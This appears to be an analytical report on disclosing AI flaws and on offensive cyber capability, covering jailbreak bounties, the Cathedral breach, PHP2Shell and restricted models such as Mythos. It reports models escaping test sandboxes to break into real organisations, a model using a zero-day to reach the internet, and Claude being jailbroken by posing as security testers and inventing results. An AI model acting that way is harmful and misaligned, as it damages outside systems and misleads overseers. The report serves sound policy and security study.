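People who find a software flaw normally wait for a fix before publishing it, but a flaw in an AI model may never be completely fixed. Publishing early makes sense if a model gives a wrong drug dose, since the warning helps patients and few attackers would want the prompt. It doesn't make sense for a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, because attackers would want it and the warning would protect few people. A single waiting period therefore suits AI flaws badly, because some endanger the public mainly through accidents and others mainly through misuse.

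### Legal protection for testers

Project Insecurity, the group that reported the OpenEMR flaws in 2018, could test that software on its own computers. A closed model runs only on its maker's computers, so an outsider needs an account and may have to break the terms of service to learn whether the safeguards work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asked AI companies for two commitments to protect good-faith research that is in the public interest and follows established disclosure practices. They would promise not to take legal action against the research, which the paper called a legal safe harbour, and not to close the researchers' accounts, which it called a technical safe harbour.

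The second promise has little equivalent in older software, where a hostile company could threaten researchers but could not usually take away their copy of the program. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that companies should not judge good faith at their "sole discretion", as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. Otherwise, a company that disliked a finding could decide afterwards that the researcher had acted in bad faith.

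Companies reasonably worry that a researcher who asks a chatbot forty times how to make a nerve agent looks much the same in the logs as a terrorist who does. Longpre's group suggested that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, and that people who lost their accounts should be able to appeal. Vetting would help an academic with institutional backing more than it would help the nurse, who found the problem by chance.

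### Flaw reports at DEF CON in 2024

The AI Village tried a fuller reporting process at DEF CON in August 2024, a year after its first mass red-teaming exercise. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. Participants could choose what to look for. They produced evaluations, which are sets of tests that measure how a model behaves, instead of submitting one bad conversation.

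A panel from OLMo's safety programme acted as the vendor. It decided whether a report justified changing the model's documentation, and paid cash to participants who showed that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, capabilities or hazards. If the documentation had said that OLMo answered medical questions reliably, and a participant had shown that it gave dangerous doses in 30 of 100 varied tests, the panel could have accepted the report and corrected the claim without anyone having to agree on what every chatbot should say.

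This design deals with two of the difficulties. The documentation provides a standard for judging the model's behaviour, and a set of tests captures results that vary between runs. The design also replaces the patch with a correction to the documentation, which a company can finish. But that correction protects only people who read it, and the model still gives the dangerous dose. The exercise also depended on a cooperative vendor whose own staff judged the reports. McGregor and colleagues drew lessons about staffing as well as procedures and the reports themselves, since a company that invites this kind of evidence needs people who can assess it.

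In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed an industry-wide system for reporting AI flaws. Finders would fill in a standard form stating which system and version they had tested, what happened, how to reproduce it, which policy it broke and whom it might harm. Companies would accept reports about all kinds of flaws, not only security flaws, and protect the people who sent them. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every company whose products might have the same weakness. *FLARE-AI* (2026) continued this work.

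The centre is the most useful part, because without it the nurse would have to guess which companies to contact. It would coordinate reports of AI flaws, as CERT/CC does for ordinary software. It would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, many with no complete fix, so attackers would want to break into it. It could not make a company act on the reports.

Recent flaws in the tools around models show both the need for coordination and its limits. Many products use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the protocol, including some from Amazon. Developers had fixed the five flaws the firm had made public, but many it had reported privately were still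 unfixed in late November. These were conventional software flaws, which are the easier kind to repair.

### Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks

Anthropic avoided much of the uncertainty by paying for one narrowly defined failure, a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets past the safeguards on every forbidden question. It had built filters that screen what users type and what the model writes, mainly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

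In the first trial, invited testers had about two months to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic reported that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so the company built a more practical version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025.

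The public version had eight levels, each with one question. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass them all and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour of testing, although nearly all the participants earned nothing.

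The bounty's rules defined in advance what counted as a flaw and gave testers permission to look for it. Flaws were also easier to repair, because a company can retrain a filter without retraining the model behind it. But its scope was very narrow. Neither the nurse's discovery nor evidence that a model discriminates against job applicants would have qualified. The two trials also give different impressions of the same approach. The filters that nobody beat were too strict to sell, and the more practical ones were beaten in less than a week.

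### Cathedral and the limits of good faith

In October 2026, a dispute about Anthropic's business systems raised the question of what good-faith research permits. The security start-up Cathedral had been founded months earlier by four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral worked under Anthropic's disclosure programme, which lets outsiders test the company's systems and report what they find.

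According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Its AI agents then turned to commercial software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and administration, and broke in within 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. The two companies disagree about much of what the breach means. The table is based on Chowdhary and on the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's reporting.

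| Point in dispute | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | It followed best practice for security research | It did not fully follow the programme's rules |
| Data | It kept access to the absolute minimum | It reached a limited set of systems, with some business contacts and basic account records |
| Openness | It reported the findings and told the software suppliers | It did not disclose everything it had done |
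| Importance | Weak business software can endanger the most advanced companies | It exaggerated the danger to national security, since it never reached model weights, code or customers' conversations |

Cathedral can make a good case that it had permission to begin testing and that its findings were valuable. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report for the Post and thought the problem was significant. He said that outside applications are a risk for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. The disclosure led to repairs, and Anthropic switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed them.

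It is less clear whether Cathedral had permission to continue. Anthropic can invite people to test its own systems, but it cannot permit them to attack another company's servers. If Cathedral's agents used a flaw on a supplier's side, Cathedral may have needed the supplier's consent as well. Neither company has named the suppliers, so outsiders cannot tell whether that consent was needed.

The amount of data a tester opens also matters. Under the US Justice Department's 2022 policy, prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, who are expected to work in a way designed to avoid harm. A tester can often prove access by opening one record and stopping. Cathedral might have needed salaries, transcripts and messages to demonstrate separate routes into the system, or its agents might have just kept going. An agent can open a thousand files before its operator reads about the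 first, so a firm that wants to minimize access has to build in a limit before testing starts.

Anthropic's most serious charge is that Cathedral left out part of its activity, because a company needs the full list to know what to repair and whom to warn. The logs could show whether the charge is true. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that an Anthropic spokesperson told the Post that the company's monitoring had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before the report arrived, and that the company cut off access the same day. The quoted statement does not specify how much the monitoring missed.

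Both companies had reasons to present the events in their own favor. Cathedral sells AI security tools, had a valuation of $1.4 billion and held contracts with three federal agencies. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Anthropic also judged whether Cathedral had followed Anthropic's rules, an arrangement Longpre and colleagues had objected to in 2024. An independent reviewer with access to both sets of logs could have given a more credible answer, but no such reviewer exists for AI companies.

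### The PHP emergency

Cathedral used flaws in ordinary software, and AI is now finding such flaws in very large numbers. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had encouraged this for defence. The emergency over PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, showed how hard it has become to keep a flaw secret while people prepare the fix.

Two flaws in the programming language PHP, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a website's server. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, found one of them in 2024, but work on a fix stalled. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the flaws in August 2026 through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. This time the discovery came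 with a working exploit.

PHP's developers publish source code, which other organisations turn into the versions people install. In Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, a security engineer who worked on the fixes explains that they had to pass through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others before reaching most servers. The team also helped firewall companies prepare rules to protect sites that would be slow to update. Close to 100 vendors eventually took part, and the secret held for about two months before it broke down within days:

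- On 16 October one of the original researchers told the software company Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw itself, using a leading AI model and a basic prompt.
- On 17 October somebody made the first known attempts to exploit the flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
- News then leaked a day before the planned announcement, as Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day.
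- On 21 October Chainguard published repaired versions at 07:41 UTC, more than six hours before the agreed time of 14:00.

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the argument that followed. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said the flaw had been easy to find, much was already public, and other vendors had confirmed attacks. Disclosure guidelines allow early release once attacks begin. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the vendors had seen only failed probes and that Chainguard had not consulted the PHP team before acting.

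Barnes sides with Adermann because somebody is always probing, so probing alone cannot justify ending an embargo. That rule is sound, but Lorenc's fear had some basis, since Amazon later said there had been some exploitation before the release (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). Chainguard's early release helped people who installed its versions at once, but it also let attackers compare the old and new code and work out the flaw while other distributors were still packaging their fixes.

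Whittaker concludes that coordinated disclosure worked, because the embargo largely held and no mass hacking followed at first. He also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the profession had overreacted. The lack of a disaster doesn't settle the question, because many sites had gone offline or prepared in advance and might otherwise have been hacked.

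### Whether secrecy still works

An embargo protects users only while attackers do not know about the flaw. Suppose the chance that an attacker independently finds a flaw is 0.1% a day. Over a 60-day embargo, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6%, which is a reasonable risk to take for a well-prepared fix. If AI raises the daily chance to 2%, the risk is about 70% over 60 days and 13% over just one week. These figures are invented to illustrate why a waiting period that suited human researchers may be too long now.

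Chainguard's discovery is the best evidence in the PHP case that the daily chance has risen, but it is weakened by the fact that the company already knew PHP had a serious flaw. A hint like that saves an attacker from searching everything else. Rumours about a coming fix are therefore more dangerous than they used to be, even if they contain no technical detail.

Secrecy also ends abruptly once a patch is public. When WordPress, the website software, released an emergency patch on 17 July 2026, attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). The patch came out on a Friday, so an administrator who installs updates every Monday would have been far too late. A shorter embargo helps little unless the fix can also reach servers quickly, which was the purpose of the two months of preparation for PHP.

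A hurried fix can miss something. PHP's developers had to find every place where the same mistake occurred, and they published a further warning two days after the release. Arghire (2026) reports in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that in November researchers described another flaw that reopened the attack path.

PHP had a team paid to drop everything else, but many open-source projects have only volunteers, and AI has greatly increased the number of reports they receive. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws that its models had found in 680 projects, and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and developers may have fixed flaws without telling the company. Even so, publishing the rest on a fixed date will expose flaws that nobody has had time to repair, while waiting will leave users unaware of them as attackers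 search the same code.

Anthropic has outside firms check its findings before it reports them, and considers how many reports a project already has, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. These steps make the reports easier to handle, but projects still need people to write the patches. The PHP Foundation wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for that work. A company that finds thousands of flaws could also send a tested patch with each report, which would help a volunteer more than a longer deadline.

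### Incident reports under state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require AI developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, rather than leaving disclosure voluntary.

| | Coordinated disclosure | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Whoever finds the flaw | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
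| What they report | A weakness, whether or not anyone has been hurt | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
| To whom | Whoever can fix it, and later the public | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How soon | By agreement | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |

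New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days are deadlines for telling an official about an incident, while the waiting period in vulnerability disclosure is a delay before telling the public. A short period is therefore less risky for an incident report than for a disclosure, as long as the state keeps the report safe. But a first report made on a short deadline will often be incomplete, because a company may need weeks to work out why a model misbehaved.

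The legal definition of a critical safety incident is meant to cover only rare events. SB 53 covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over a model, but only if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, except in a test meant to provoke this. New York's list is similar. The nurse's dangerous dose, a universal jailbreak and Cathedral's intrusion would probably not qualify.

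A more serious case may also fall outside SB 53. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had left test environments and broken into the systems of three real organisations, none of which had noticed. The Record reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm helping with the tests, that left the machines connected to the internet. Nobody reported a death or injury, so Anthropic may have had no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone. In ordinary disclosure the affected organisation hears first, but one of the three had still not heard from Anthropic when the company published its account.

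Outside researchers gain little from either law. California's SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but an outside researcher seldom has the internal logs needed to recognise one. The state will publish anonymised summaries, but the original reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether a known weakness has caused harm. SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, but not independent testers. Neither law requires a company to respond to a flaw report, warn other developers whose models may share the flaw, or restore a researcher's account after suspending it.

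## Offensive cyber capability as a reason to restrict models

AI's ability to find software flaws has put PHP's developers under pressure, and it has also led AI companies to hold back some of their models. The companies borrowed threat modelling from computer security to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, but they have to consider everyone the model might help someone attack, not only themselves.

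Threat modeling is now closely tied to model release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI uses "threat models that take our safeguards into account" to estimate how likely severe harm would be once people are using a model. A group of its leaders then recommends which safeguards to require.

### From an attacker to a safeguard

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model would help a gang hold a hospital to ransom. It could work through six steps:

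1. Describe the attacker and the target, such as five criminals of moderate skill and a hospital with some outdated computers.
2. Divide the attack into stages. The gang has to study the hospital, prepare its tools, get in, stay hidden and lock the files.
3. Find the stage that costs the gang most in time, money or skill. A model that helps there gives the most uplift.
4. Test the model on tasks from that stage, in a network sealed off from real computers.
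5. Set a threshold, meaning a result that would make the gang a much greater danger.
6. Choose a safeguard for models that reach the threshold, such as training them to refuse, filtering requests or limiting who may use them.

The third step matters because a model's help is worth little at stages attackers already find easy. As an invented example, suppose an attack costs $50,000, including $30,000 to find a way in and $5,000 to write convincing emails. A model that cuts the cost of the emails by 90% lowers the total to $45,500, while one that cuts the cost of getting in by 90% lowers it to $23,000. This is the same reasoning as in the Malicious Use of AI report, applied to each stage of an attack instead of to phishing alone.

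*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes a method of this kind developed at Google DeepMind. Mikel Rodriguez had earlier worked at MITRE, and his co-author Allan Dafoe had co-written the Malicious Use of AI report. The team studied detailed records of past breaches and more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. From these they chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of zero-days.

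They then divided each type of attack into the seven stages of the "cyberattack chain", a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin that runs from studying the target to achieving the attacker's goal. To find the expensive stages, they analysed timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate relative costs in historical cases. They compared the result to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. If AI makes a typical basket of attacks cheaper, defenders can see which stage became cheaper and strengthen their defences there. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) explain that older schemes such as MITRE's ATT&CK were not designed for attackers who use AI.

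DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, a firm that later renamed itself Irregular. The challenges were unpublished, so the answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data. The model had 30 turns to find a hidden piece of text in each challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of an approach that had failed.

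The model's success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on writing malware, 11% on gathering information and about 6% on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could make attackers faster but would not give them breakthrough abilities. They also found that the field's tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and gave too little coverage to evasion, where this model did best.

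DeepMind's method is more useful to a defender than a single hacking score, but the published results are mainly success rates, not the "cost differential score" that Rodriguez and colleagues wanted for each model. A hospital can't work out from a 40% success rate how much money a gang would save. The results also dated quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise between August and November 2025. That was a different test, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a model tested in spring could be a poor guide to one released in autumn.

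### Cyber thresholds at three companies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all written rules for how dangerous capabilities should affect release, but they measure danger differently. All three have revised their rules repeatedly, so the table gives dates.

| Company | Cyber threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (2025 wording) | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | OpenAI does not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk |
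| OpenAI, "Critical" (2025 wording) | The model finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help | OpenAI also needs safeguards while it is still developing the model |
| Google (February 2025 wording) | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cut their cost by a factor of about ten | Google adds safeguards, tests them and argues in a safety case that they are adequate |
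| Anthropic (2025 and 2026) | In 2025 the company listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, without a fixed threshold | Since February 2026 it has assessed risks in published reports, some of which outsiders review |

Google's threshold comes closest to the DeepMind method because it refers to cost, but someone has to estimate what an attack would have cost without AI. OpenAI's depends more on what a model can do by itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from 2025, objected that models might "massively boost" human hackers long before they automated anything, and called the Critical threshold extremely high. It also argued, in OpenAI's favour, that a company running the model on its own computers will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and can then withdraw the model.

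The Critical threshold soon looked closer. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model might reach High. In August 2026 it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. A company that waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold may act too late, because once a model passes nearly every test, the tests can no longer show how much more it could do. OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-6 Astra that autumn. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* now has risk tiers for cyber offence, as well as for weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

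Anthropic has moved away from automatic triggers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy, in 2023, promised to pause development if it could not implement the required safeguards before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Four more versions followed in under five months, up to version 3.4 in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Frequent revision lets a policy keep up with the models but makes it hard for outsiders to hold the company to any version.

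Testing models for offensive cyber capability can itself cause harm. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), this happened partly because Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they treated real computers as part of the exercise. In an earlier incident at OpenAI, a model used a zero-day to get onto the internet, so a sealed test network has to withstand the hacking skills it is used to test.

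### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected people using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' computers, and it attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. It banned the accounts over the following ten days, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

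The operators got round Claude's training by posing as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms who were testing defences. They chose the targets, and the AI agents then surveyed networks, looked for flaws, exploited them and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People stepped in mainly to approve the next stage, and Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes.

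The agents also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work or "discoveries" that were already public, so somebody had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operators relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools, so their advance was to coordinate known methods quickly.

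Security practitioners complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence. Security companies usually publish traces of an attack, such as the network addresses the hackers used or fingerprints of their files, so that others can search their own records for them. Anthropic's report does not include such traces, the victims' names, or the evidence that China was responsible.

Anthropic responds that it shared information with the affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners. It has reasonable grounds for keeping some of it private, since victims may want confidentiality and the attackers' instructions to Claude would help imitators. Common tools also leave few distinctive traces. But nobody else can check the claims about China or the 80–90% figure. Anthropic supports that figure by citing the operation's speed, which reached several requests per second.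 That speed shows that software sent the requests, but an ordinary network scanner is also faster than any person, so only the logs could show how many of the decisions the model made.

The attacks that followed in 2026 make the general account more believable, but they do not confirm its details. Anthropic asked why anyone should keep building such models, and answered that defenders need the same abilities. It said it had used Claude extensively to investigate this campaign.

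### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Five months later, Anthropic restricted a model before anybody could misuse it. On 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Mythos had found, almost entirely without human guidance, thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

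In the announcement, Anthropic pointed to what Mythos could do and did not invoke any formal threshold. It expected other developers to match the model's abilities before long, and said it needed better ways to detect and block dangerous outputs. Until it had them, selected defenders would use the model to repair important software.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch of Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of it and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

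Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, the US agency that helps protect banks and power plants, did not have Mythos in April, although other government agencies were using it. Letting a company choose who gets access had the awkward result that the agency responsible for warning everyone else had to rely on a briefing. CISA had begun testing the model by June.

By late May the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

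Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table shows the progress of the flaws found in those scans from discovery to repair, using figures from its May 2026 *Project Glasswing* update.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos reported a possible flaw of any severity | 23,019 |
| Mythos rated it high or critical | 6,202 |
| An outside firm or Anthropic checked it | 1,752 |
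| The check found a real flaw | 1,587 |
| The check also confirmed a high or critical rating | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers of a high or critical flaw | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws people checked were real, a good rate for automated reports. Mythos was less reliable about severity, since more than a third of those it had rated high or critical were less serious or false. The main difficulty, shown in the last two rows, was patching. Only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported had a patch, though many reports were recent and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

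Companies that own their code can patch it faster. Customers of another Anthropic product used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. Glasswing probably helped such organisations most, since they can pay engineers to fix the flaws the model finds.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has the same general purpose as Glasswing but is aimed at different defenders, such as Ukraine and American utilities. An electricity company mostly runs software that other people wrote, so it can use a model to find weak points in its network but must wait for its suppliers to repair their products. Glasswing began with the suppliers, whose repairs protect nobody until customers install them. The programmes therefore complement each other more than they compete.

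A company that decides who can access its model also controls much of the evidence about how dangerous the model is. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that such secrecy might conceal competitive motives. Glasswing partners at first had to keep their findings confidential, but by May Anthropic was letting them publish, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Mozilla's patches and the British institute's tests now provide evidence that doesn't come from Anthropic alone.

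### Senator Warner's statement

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command. The Economist quoted the remark, and social media users were soon presenting it as news that an AI had hacked the NSA.

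Warner was speaking at a public Senate hearing, where nobody could confirm what Rudd had told him. The hearing's official page, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses: one from a technology trade association, two from think tanks, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. None came from the NSA or the armed forces. Warner mentioned the test briefly, to argue that the government should require tests of leading models before release.

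An anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, published in KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together through Project Glasswing, and it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

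Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, the Economist writer who had quoted Warner, also cautioned against taking the quote literally. He wrote that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and that he should have added caveats. Security advisers were similarly cautious in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), treating the test as a reason to isolate old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernise, and to improve intruder detection.

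The missing facts make a large difference. Classified networks normally have no connection to the public internet, so the testers presumably gave the model access that a foreign hacker would first have to gain. They may also have given it passwords or source code. A model that goes from an ordinary staff account to full control of a network in hours would be alarming, but it would not have "broken in" from outside. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) concludes that the only verifiable claim is that a powerful model quickly found weaknesses in a controlled test. Even that claim rests on a senator's second-hand account and one unnamed official.

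Warner continued to press the administration in August, when he and four other Democratic senators asked it to explain how it judges whether a model endangers national security, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

### The June shutdown and the security experts' letter

By the time Warner spoke, Anthropic had started to sell the same technology to the public. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of its new Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon reported a way round the safeguards, and on 12 June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic said it had to switch both off for every customer to comply. Straight Arrow describes the order as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to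 an AI model. The British AI Security Institute was among those who lost access.

Two days later a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. KIRO 7 and Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) report that more than 100 people signed, including executives and researchers from Adobe, Nvidia, Zoom and Sophos. The signatories wrote that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The jailbreak had only got Fable to review code for security problems, which they did not consider an offensive ability. According to SC Media, they added that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the open Chinese model Kimi could do similar work.

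Stamos and the other signers accepted that the models were skilled at hacking but declined to treat them as a special danger. They reasoned that restrictions would take the tool away from defenders, who follow the rules, while attackers would use something else. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", had taken a different view in April, when he accepted Anthropic's case for giving the software industry time to prepare (Willison 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

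The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Willison defended a delay that gave defenders the model first, while the letter opposed an order that took a model away from defenders. Willison and the signers were judging who should have a hacking tool, a narrower question than whether AI threatens humanity, so the letter is poor evidence of what its signers think about loss of control.

The evidence supports the letter's claim better for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Anthropic agrees that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they are worse than Mythos at finding the most sophisticated ones and at turning flaws into attacks. The British institute rated Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. If the signers are right that the difference is small, the case for Glasswing is also weaker, because there is less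 reason to restrict a model whose capabilities anyone can get elsewhere. Many signers used such models at work, which gave them relevant experience and a reason to want the order lifted.

Anthropic was again offering Mythos models to vetted customers by the autumn. In October it set up three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer automatic blocks for those who qualify, and moved the Glasswing members into one of the tiers.

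### Whether restriction stops attackers

Zhuo and colleagues (2026) argue that safeguards on models fail against the attackers who matter, because those attackers can use open models and remove the safeguards. They conclude that defenders need AI agents that can attack, to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The finalists in DARPA's contest had already built systems that did part of this, proving that a flaw was real by triggering it.

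Events in autumn 2026 support the argument about open models. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Limits on Mythos would not have stopped those using open models, and those using resold access had bypassed companies' customer checks.

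But the same agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. That fits DeepMind's emphasis on cost and counts against the idea that every defender needs an offensive agent. A hospital that has not installed last month's updates would gain more from installing them than from an agent that finds new vulnerabilities.

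Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, a restriction that might survive open release. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%, probably because much of the skill comes from general programming ability. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone with suitable data can try to train the missing knowledge back in. Doing so takes more effort than undoing a model's training to refuse requests, which will deter some criminals.

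Moonshot's approach also weakens the model for everybody, including a hospital's security staff. Access tiers avoid this by basing access on who the user is. They would have made the 2025 espionage campaign harder. Its operators only had to tell Claude that they worked for security firms, and a verification programme would have checked that claim outside the conversation. A criminal gang may struggle to pass that check, but an intelligence service can set up a real company with real staff or steal a verified customer's account.

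Supporters of restriction can accept all this and still want a delay. The British institute estimates that open models lag behind closed ones by about four to seven months, so keeping a new model private gives defenders roughly that long. The value of the delay depends on how many flaws people repair during it. Seven months after Glasswing began, Anthropic knew of patches for only one in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported.
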